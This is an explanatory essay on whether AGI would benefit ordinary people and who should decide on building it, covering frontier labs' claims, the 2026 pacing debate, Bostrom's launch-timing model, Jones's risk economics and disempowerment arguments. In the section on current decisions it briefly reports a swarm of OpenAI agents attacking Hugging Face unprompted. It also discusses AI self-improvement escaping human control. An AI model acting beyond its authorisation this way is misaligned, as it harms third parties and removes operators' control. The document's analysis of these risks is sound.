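# Should society settle whether AGI benefits ordinary people before building it, and who should decide?

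## What is being asked, and who decides now?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as a typical human. Superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A few companies, called frontier labs because they train the most capable AI models, are trying to build such systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the most prominent, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. Leaders of these companies say that AGI will benefit everyone, or that they intend it to. Critics doubt that the benefit will reach ordinary people, meaning people whom AGI would affect but who do not build it, regulate it or own a large stake in it. Some critics add that a private company has no standing to decide whether to build AGI, however large the benefit.

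### Why people dispute the definitions

OpenAI alone has published two definitions of AGI. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A later company page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Software that did most paid desk work cheaply but never had an original idea might meet the charter's definition but not the later one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses a different standard in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, with every interface available to a person working remotely.

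Better measurement would probably not end the disagreement over what counts as AGI. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) treat intelligence as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates behaviour, and they sort definitions of AGI by the value judgements they contain. A definition tied to economic value gives less weight to other work, such as caring for a parent. A definition that leaves out physical tasks ranks mental work above manual work, whereas Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's proposed test requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee. Researchers also disagree about whether results alone matter or the machine must reach them by human-like processes. The choice of definition affects what "benefit" could mean. Any system that fits the definition in OpenAI's charter is a possible substitute for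 a wage earner's labour, while a system that only discovers drugs need not be.

The meaning of "superintelligence" is no more settled. Meta promised "personal superintelligence for everyone" in 2025, and Quartz's *Meta restructures AI teams to focus on superintelligence* defined it as systems that do tasks as well as or better than humans, which is closer to AGI. Musk announced on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence was already here, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote the same day only that it "is arriving", in a post that Common Dreams quotes.

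### Three questions that people run together

People debating AGI often treat three questions as one: whether AGI would be good for ordinary people, whether someone must settle that before development continues, and who has the right to settle it. Answering any one of these leaves the others open.

Someone who expects AGI to cure her illness and make most of what she buys cheaper may still object that nobody authorised a company to build it, just as a patient may object to a successful operation he never agreed to. Her objection is about legitimacy. A legitimate decision gives the people subject to it reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. In her view, good results do not make a decision legitimate afterwards.

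Other combinations are just as consistent. A man may expect to lose his job to AGI and still think that companies are free to build whatever the law allows. Someone else may want AGI handled as many countries handle medicines, where a company must show that a drug works before selling it and appointed experts judge the evidence without a vote of patients. A third person may think that only an elected government can decide about AGI, but that it may go ahead on a guess about whether ordinary people will benefit, as governments do when they enter wars.

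The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development makes two of these demands. In Longterm Wiki's copy, the letter says that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and that developers should build powerful systems only "once we are confident that their effects will be positive". An elected government that gambled on AGI would meet the first demand but not the second. A panel of scientists working for the labs that approved AGI after ten years of tests would come closer to meeting the second than the first.

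Prior authorisation requires a collective decision in favour of development before it continues. It combines a view about when to decide with a view about who should decide, and a person can accept it whatever they expect of AGI. In practice, though, the questions of benefit, timing and authority affect one another. The case for seeking approval first is stronger if a mistake could not be undone, and whether it could depends on facts about the technology.

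### The companies' claim to act for everyone

OpenAI makes the broadest version of the claim in its charter, where it says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", borrowing the legal term for a trustee's obligation to put someone else's interests first. It promises to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first and start helping it. A beneficiary can normally take a trustee to court, but the charter contains no procedure by which humanity, or anyone on its behalf, could hold OpenAI to the duty.

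OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman restated the company's commitments in April 2026. Euronews (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that both include the mission of benefiting all of humanity, but the new one puts more emphasis on society adapting to each level of AI capability. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that democratic processes should govern key decisions about AI, so that they are "not just made by AI labs". That is a considerable concession, but he doesn't name any decision that OpenAI would hand over or any body that would receive it. He also doesn't repeat the promise to stop competing. Instead, he expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious problems before it proceeds.

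Much of what OpenAI offers the public is access to its products, but a subscriber can have full use of a model without any influence over whether the company trains the next one. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman describes only two futures, one in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which control is decentralised among people, and leaves out a market of many competing providers. This framing allows OpenAI to remain a central supplier and still present itself as a force for decentralisation. OpenAI's older statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, expresses hope for a global conversation on how to govern AI systems, distribute their benefits and share access, but these topics all presuppose that somebody builds the systems.

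Amodei (2026) makes a more guarded claim for Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. He says that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", which is less than a say in whether it should exist.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, offers a theory of why such texts resemble each other. He borrows the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared and publicly performed vision of the desirable future that technology will bring, which also implies who should lead the way there. He closely reads two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and finds the same four moves in each:

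- The author disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to forecast a doubled human lifespan.
- AGI appears as the next stage of history. Altman runs from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age", so that a series of investment decisions looks like fate.
- The author admits risks, but the admission leaves the forecast as it was.
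- The company comes to seem indispensable, while its commercial interests go unmentioned.

Barkett infers that the two firms' position produces the pattern more than either leader's personality does, since competitors have reasons to sound different. His evidence is thin for a claim about structure. He has only two essays and no comparable firm that writes differently, and he grants that imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of the similarity. He also acknowledges that close reading cannot show whether the public believes what the essays say.

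The 2026 texts only partly fit Barkett's scheme. Amodei's September essay names commercial incentives as a cause of danger, and the risks it describes change his conclusion, because he now wants to slow down. Wang attacks the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. The claim to be indispensable remains and is now more explicit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. Barkett's point about authorship also holds up. The sick and the poor of the developing world are the most prominent beneficiaries in the 2024 essays, and they had no part in deciding what AGI should be for.

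### Who decides at present

The leaders of each frontier lab decide what to train and when to release it, within legal limits, but none of them decides how fast the whole field moves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the result: the people building AI increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but none believes that their own company can slow down alone. Even so, Wang says that Meta delayed the launch of its Muse model for months to work on safety, though holding back one product does not by itself slow a company's rivals.

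On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading labs published a statement about this problem, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people signed. According to Fortune (2026), they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In the text, which the newsletter writer thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories warn that automated AI research could outrun human understanding and control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to slow it if needed, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

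Some state legislators asked the labs to restrain themselves, even though staff at those labs were looking to the federal government. In a letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety, which are among the strongest in the country, called on the labs to work together on pace. They wrote that this kind of coordination was probably the only mechanism capable of preventing a catastrophe.

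Amodei's September essay was an attempt to break the deadlock. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, a target that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed three steps:

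1. Each lab gives outside evaluators lasting access of the kind that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He notes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
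3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. The essay lists extra time for public deliberation as a further advantage of slowing down, after technical work on safety.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Musk replied "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown, according to Notizie.it's *Meta AI*.

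Investors also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that it was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects that the head of the company winning the race should not set its speed, even if his concern is sincere. This objection has force against voluntary coordination between labs, but less against the parts of the plan that call on governments to compel the labs, including Anthropic. Amodei's answer to the charge of self-regulation is mostly that legislation is slow. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree so ponderous that saying hello takes him a day. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to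 pace AI development*, Amodei wants companies to set standards while legislation catches up.

The governments with the most power over this were less interested in slowing down. President Donald Trump responded that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese side dismissed the proposal as a Cold War playbook, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei had given some grounds for that charge, since he also wanted tighter controls on exporting advanced chips to China. The two governments did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

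On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In November Amodei described it as advocating industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The accord gives the US president a visible role, but because it is voluntary, the companies still decide whether to train a new model.

Wang's post in November came after a mathematician at Anthropic said he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with help from the company's Claude model. Nobody had verified the proof at the time. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of unconstrained AI self-improvement, and he urged the whole industry to leave its "default path".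 Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that government should force it to. Fithian's alternative, quoted in Common Dreams, is to stop training new frontier models, negotiate an agreement with China, and let society deliberate widely, with democratic government setting the agenda instead of the industry.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced such a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place, and create a cabinet-level agency. What the bill covers would depend heavily on how it defines superintelligence, a word on which Musk and Wang already disagree.

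In the same month as Wang's post, Amodei proposed a rival programme of legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He calls a halt or pause infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. Such a law would give outsiders some control over how fast and how carefully the labs work, but on his account Anthropic would still decide whether to stop altogether.

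## Would people alive today gain enough in life and health to justify the risk?

Leaders of AI companies often point to medicine when they explain how AGI would benefit everyone. If they are right, delaying AGI means more people will die of ageing and disease, which cause most of the world's 62 million or so deaths each year. But if AGI turns out to be unsafe, launching it could kill everyone alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs these possibilities and concludes that even a high risk of extinction is often worth accepting for the sake of people alive today. The paper surprised many of his readers because he had spent much of his career warning about human extinction.

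### The comparison with surgery

People who want to stop AGI sometimes compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison fails because a player who puts the gun down is safe, whereas everyone will still die, only more slowly, if nobody builds AGI. He gives the same answer to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

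His own comparison is with a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass, the patient might live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill him, but if it succeeds he gets many more years in better health. The patient may also be better off waiting if a better surgeon will be available soon and his heart is likely to last until then.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. He counts only people alive now. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill billions of people, but the loss of later generations does not make it worse. The view is attractive because someone who is never conceived loses nothing, while a woman who dies of cancer a year before the cure arrives loses a great deal. It is not a selfish view, since a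 person who holds it may spend her life saving strangers. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for separate work.

### Where the 97% comes from

In the simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. Let p be the chance that the launch kills everyone, L1 the average remaining life expectancy if it succeeds, and L0 the average remaining life expectancy without it. Launching raises life expectancy when

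(1 − p) × L1 > L0, which is the same as p < 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0, the average remaining life expectancy without AGI, at 40 years. This is roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). For L1, the life expectancy with AGI, he supposes that medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). The ceiling for p, the probability that AGI kills everyone, is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At that level, a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 expected without AGI.

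He calls 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. But the result depends heavily on that number. The table below illustrates this by keeping L0 at 40 years and varying L1. The last column applies a formula from later in the paper, which counts each year of life 3% less than the year before because it comes later.

| Life expectancy after success (L1) | Highest acceptable risk, all years equal | Highest acceptable risk, 3% discount |
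|---|---|---|
| 42 years | 5% | 2% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| 80 years | 50% | 23% |
| 200 years | 80% | 36% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |

Bostrom includes the 60-year case as a world in which ageing remains untreated. The acceptable risk in that case, 33%, is still far above what anyone would accept from a new drug for a mild illness. If AGI added only two years to the average life, a good result for most medical programmes, the highest acceptable risk would be 5%. The case for taking very large risks therefore depends on AGI coming close to abolishing ageing. Bostrom gives reasons to expect that superintelligence would speed up biology enormously, but he does not estimate how likely the 1,400-year case is.

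He also assumes that everyone gains equally. Suppose one person in ten received the 1,400 years and the other nine kept their 40. The average after success would be 176 years, and the ceiling on acceptable risk would still be high, at 77%, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any years.

### How long to wait for safer AGI

A patient can postpone an operation, and a society can postpone a launch while researchers make AGI safer. In Bostrom's next model the risk starts at p0 and falls by a fixed fraction each year, so that after t years it is p0 × e^(−rt), where r is the rate of safety progress. Meanwhile people go on dying at the present rate, m0 = 1/40 a year. After a successful launch the rate drops to m1 = 1/1,400. Expected remaining life for someone alive today is then

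E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1.

The first term counts the years that people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well, and then by 1,400 years. Waiting pays as long as the fall in risk outweighs the chance of dying in the meantime, which gives a best launch date of

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

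or zero where that expression is negative. The table shows what Bostrom's formulas give for a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, basic model | With a 3% discount | With a 3% discount and life twice as good after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 29 years | none |
| 5% | 9 years | 15 years | 6 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 11 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 4 years | 3 years |
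| 90% | 2 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |

In the basic model, an early launch is best when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. At 1% a year, safety barely improves while about 2.5% of people die annually, so people lose more by waiting than they gain. At 90% a year, a wait of less than two years removes nearly all of the risk. The best launch dates are latest at rates in between, but they can still be dangerous. With progress of 5% a year, the best date is nine years away and carries a 32% chance that everyone dies.

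Discounting favours a later launch because it reduces the value of distant centuries but hardly reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. Bostrom says that such changes alter the numbers but not his basic result. That is true when safety work goes quickly, but when it goes slowly, a modest preference for the near future changes the recommendation from launching now to waiting 29 years.

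The prospect of a better life after AGI favours launching earlier, because impatient people also want the better years to start soon. But once that life is good enough, making it a thousand times better adds little to the case for launching early, because people's main concern is then surviving to reach it.

Bostrom also allows for extra years being worth less to someone who already has many. For example, few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Research in health economics suggests this effect is mild, and using that estimate, Bostrom finds that it lengthens the waits somewhat. In the go/no-go model, it would lower the ceiling only from 97% to about 93%. But the people in that research were valuing ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether the estimate holds for a ninth century of life.

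### Why he favours speed first and a pause later

Safety research may progress unevenly. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess how well their methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months after AGI becomes available, then about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and a long period of little improvement.

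On these assumptions, safety improves fastest just after AGI exists and before anyone deploys it widely. In Bostrom's eight scenarios, where AGI becomes available immediately or after 5, 10 or 20 years, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. If the decision-maker can also choose when AGI arrives, in many cases it is best to speed up the early stage and then slow down before deployment. Speeding up brings forward the period when safety work is most productive.

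Much of this depends on the burst of progress, which he assumes rather than derives from evidence. It also requires that whoever has a finished AGI can contain it and is willing to hold it back while competitors catch up. If either is doubtful, there is more reason to slow down earlier.

Another version of the model adds safety tests. The decision-maker doesn't know whether the system's initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk at that moment. Such tests can expose a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails, instead of setting a date in advance. Bostrom adds that tests are only useful if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

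Medical progress without AGI would reduce what people lose by waiting for it. In one of his examples, people become confident that a treatment will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch AGI 50 years from now, because most people alive today could expect to see it, and they would lose no more by waiting than they now would from a ten-year delay. Readers objected that he never estimates how likely such a treatment is, even though this could change his answer more than most of the factors he models carefully. He replied that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, but that progress has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

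All of this assumes that somebody can control when AGI is launched. Bostrom warns that a pause might in practice push the work into secret or military projects, let cheap computing power accumulate so that progress is more explosive when the pause ends, or become permanent. He is most comfortable with a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends when a rival catches up, though at present the lead is only a few months. He is warier of government bans, but thinks that the United States and China might agree to stop large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors. He lists the dangers of a pause without estimating them, and says much less about what a failed campaign for one might achieve, such as more money for safety research.

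### People with little time left

A single launch date cannot suit everyone. If AGI would give twenty more years to both a woman with five years to live and a man with sixty, the go/no-go formula implies that she should accept a risk of up to 80% and he should accept no more than 25%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

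He then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Since the worse off tend to gain from an early launch, giving them priority makes the best launch date earlier. He says this holds for poor countries even though their populations are younger, because their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

The main counterargument is that a life is more or less complete at around seventy, so later years add little. If that were true, the young would have the most to lose and the best wait would be much longer. Bostrom thinks people find this plausible because old age now brings pain, loneliness and decline, which AGI might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is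 good evidence that very old people value the time they have, but weak evidence about whether they would want several more centuries, or what risk to their grandchildren they would accept to get them.

### What the life-years leave out

When Bostrom debated the paper online, many readers objected that a count of life-years leaves out things ordinary people want. People want their children to be happy and the world to carry on after them, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people want these things. He said that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He thinks the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis, which he has not yet written.

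He also said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible ethics, like a faction in a parliament, and thinks it's worth working out what that faction would want. When critics called the view far too narrow to guide a society, he answered that governments already act on narrower ones, since they spend much less on nuclear waste or climate change than on comforts for their present citizens. The critics replied that caring less about future generations is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

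The critics have the stronger argument here. Concern for parents may offset concern for children, but nothing comparable offsets the wish that humanity should survive, and even a weak form of that wish justifies a longer wait. In the case above with a 50% starting risk and progress of 5% a year, the best wait was nine years and average life expectancy was 774 years. If people would give up a tenth of that life expectancy to make extinction less likely, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%.

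Another objection is based on a footnote where Bostrom says that p could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under that reading, a plan to kill 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would score the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Almost everybody would find the plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis would be highly misleading. He added that killing people chosen by lot may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

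His reply shows that the 97% figure is not a recommendation. It doesn't answer the more general objection, which also applies to his later models, that a higher average does not entitle anyone to impose the gamble on people who would refuse it. The surgery comparison doesn't meet this objection because the patient decides for himself whether to take the risk.

Some readers pointed out that the model counts death as the worst result, when AGI might instead leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it. Bostrom notes, however, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of building one.

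The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is most worried that politicians and AI executives will treat the numbers as advice. He accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out, because Bostrom can answer attacks on the reckless conclusion by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies, while the conclusion continues to circulate. Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He suggests that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of a thousand years, would not say 95%, 20%, or even 1%. He rejects telling such people that they have misunderstood their own interests as paternalistic, and he is dismayed that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

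The charge is partly unfair. Bostrom's subtitle limits the paper to "existing people", and he says in the text that it supports no particular policy. But he makes the surgery comparison in the first lines of his abstract without limiting it to existing people, and he ends with a maxim about how fast to go. A busy official could easily remember the comparison and the maxim but forget the qualifications.

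### When the gain is mostly money

Bostrom's results come almost entirely from longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept if AI mainly makes them richer. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. A year of life in the United States is usually valued at about $250,000, six times what an average person consumes in a year. That ratio rises as people grow richer, because they gain less from each extra purchase and have more reason to stay alive. With these figures, it makes sense to stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

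How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich a person already is. People should then run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start, even when γ is 1.

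In a second model the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the technology. Jones works out the highest risk worth taking:

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | 10% yearly growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ close to 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The middle column shows that when γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of only a few per cent. Jones finds these values more plausible than those of 1 or below. If AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, as in the last column, the acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter. Extra years don't lose value the way extra purchases do, because a person can weigh a lower chance of dying from disease directly against a higher chance of dying from AI.

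A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. If γ is 2, both estimates are higher than the 4.9% risk that rapid growth alone would justify, but much lower than the 29% that rapid growth with doubled lifespans would justify. Two people who agree about the danger and the value of money could therefore still disagree about whether to build AGI, if only one of them expects it to extend life.

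The 2023 model also implies that poor people should be willing to take more risk than rich people, because extra consumption benefits them more. Bostrom makes a similar point about the worse off, and both arguments hold only if the gains reach them. Jones acknowledges that nobody in his model can delay the technology or pay to make it safer. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, but concedes that many people think these differ, which could justify more caution.

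Jones's 2025 paper estimates how much to spend on AI safety. Its main calculation counts only people alive now, whereas the 2023 paper also gives weight to future generations. US government agencies value an American life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than average annual output per person. In the baseline case, with a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, the US should spend 15.8% of its national income every year on reducing that risk. Across a wide range of assumptions, the recommended share averages more than 8%, and spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most cases. Spending little makes sense mainly when the risk is low and safety work is ineffective. The effectiveness of safety work is largely a guess, and the baseline assumes that spending a full year's national income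 would remove half of the risk that money can remove.

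## Who would receive the income and hold the power?

Bostrom and Jones mostly calculate with averages, which can rise while most people get poorer. Who receives the income depends largely on the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the labour share in the United States has stayed at about 60% for over a century, but they expect AI to push it towards zero.

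### How wages can fall while output doubles

Suppose AGI doubles a country's output from 100 to 200, while the labour share (the share of income that goes to workers) falls from 60% to 25% because machines do much of the work. Total wages then fall from 60 to 50, and income from capital rises from 40 to 150. At a labour share of 25%, output would have to reach 2.4 times its original level (60/25) to keep total wages where they were. The 25% is only an illustration, since nobody knows how far the share would fall.

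Whether a family loses depends on what it receives besides wages. Suppose a country has 100 people who all earn the same wage, and their average income is $50,000. After AGI, that wage drops from $30,000 to $25,000. The table shows what happens to the ninety poorest people under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Income of each of the ninety before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The richest ten own all the capital | $30,000 | $25,000 |
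| The same, but after AGI the state taxes capital income at 42% and pays the money to the ninety | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| The ninety own half of the capital | $41,000 | $67,000 |
| Everyone owns an equal share | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In the first case, the income of each of the ten owners rises from $230,000 to $775,000. A tax of only 6% on capital income would spare the ninety a loss. They would also avoid a loss if they owned about 8% of the capital from the start. Even with the 42% tax, the owners' income doubles. There is enough output to make everybody richer, so the outcome depends on whether the people with the power to share it have a reason to.

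Falling prices don't automatically protect wage earners, because a doubling of output after inflation already accounts for cheaper goods. Workers would break even only if the things they buy became a sixth cheaper relative to everything else. Legal advice or tuition could become that much cheaper, but housing and food could become relatively more expensive if, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, AI companies compete with people for land, energy and raw materials.

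### The hopeful case

Amodei gives the best-known version of the hopeful case in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. Cures can lengthen the lives of people who own no shares in the companies that found them, as vaccines did. AI could also make expertise cheap enough for people who now go without it. A family that cannot afford a lawyer, a private tutor or a specialist doctor has more to gain from software that does those jobs for a few dollars than a family that already employs all three.

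Amodei is less sure that AI will reduce poverty than that it will produce inventions, because corrupt officials and poor infrastructure can keep a good technology from the people who need it. He describes growth of 20% a year in developing countries as a dream scenario. On jobs, he argues that when AI does 90% of a task, the person who does the remaining 10% becomes more productive and better paid. But he grants that this will stop once AI is better and cheaper at nearly everything, and that society will then have to organise the economy differently. He and the pessimists therefore disagree less about long-run wages than about what governments and companies will do when wages no longer support most people.

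Competition between AI companies is another reason for hope. The online essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* warns that even an AGI that does exactly what its maker wants could impose the maker's values on everyone else. One reader replied that if Google built an AGI that served only Google, another company could sell one that served its customers, and customers would buy that one. Many technologies spread this way, and the reply is a good one as long as the customers have money. In the first row of the table, the ten owners' share of all income rises from 46% before doubling to 78% after, and sellers would cater to them.

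### Why states and companies might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people reasonably well today for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have to keep people educated, healthy and fairly content. If AI does the work, governments and companies no longer need people in these roles, and people lose much of the money and leverage that make their votes and purchases effective.

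Competition could take income and power from the public without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps human officers may fear a rival whose machines decide faster. People might remain comfortable while their share of economic decisions shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is rich.

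*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a state after AGI to one that depends on oil revenue. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries with abundant natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than comparable countries with varied economies. A government that relies on taxing workers builds schools because educated workers bring in more tax, while one that relies on selling oil needs only enough roads and workers to get the oil to port. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and still needs some human labour.

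In Drago and Laine's account, once AI can do entry-level work, most firms will at first hire fewer beginners rather than dismiss anyone. As the systems improve, firms will cut junior staff, then managers, and in a few cases the chief executive. They call the last step speculative and note that regulation, unions and high costs could slow the whole process. Parents will still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine argue that someone must also be willing to fund the schools. The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did a fifth of all valuable work, employers and governments would continue to need them.

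Oil states have a more mixed record than the name "curse" implies. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each was ruled throughout by an autocrat who had taken power in the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine, who take these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, also compare Norway, which gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which gets about a third from mining. Norwegians are among the richest people in the world, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese live on less than $2.15 a day. Relying on resource income evidently weakens a government's motive to care for its people but doesn't determine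 how it treats them.

Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats who provide generous welfare do so because they fear revolt. Drago and Laine reply that an autocrat with AI surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear and could withdraw that welfare. This seems right for dictatorships, but it has little bearing on countries where voters can remove their rulers.

### Whether voters could still tax the winners

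People who lose their jobs in a democracy keep their votes, and they would far outnumber the owners of AI companies. They could vote for the 6% tax or the 42% one. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them. Drago and Laine cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but well-established democracies did not. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse, and worry that few countries are as well governed as Norway.

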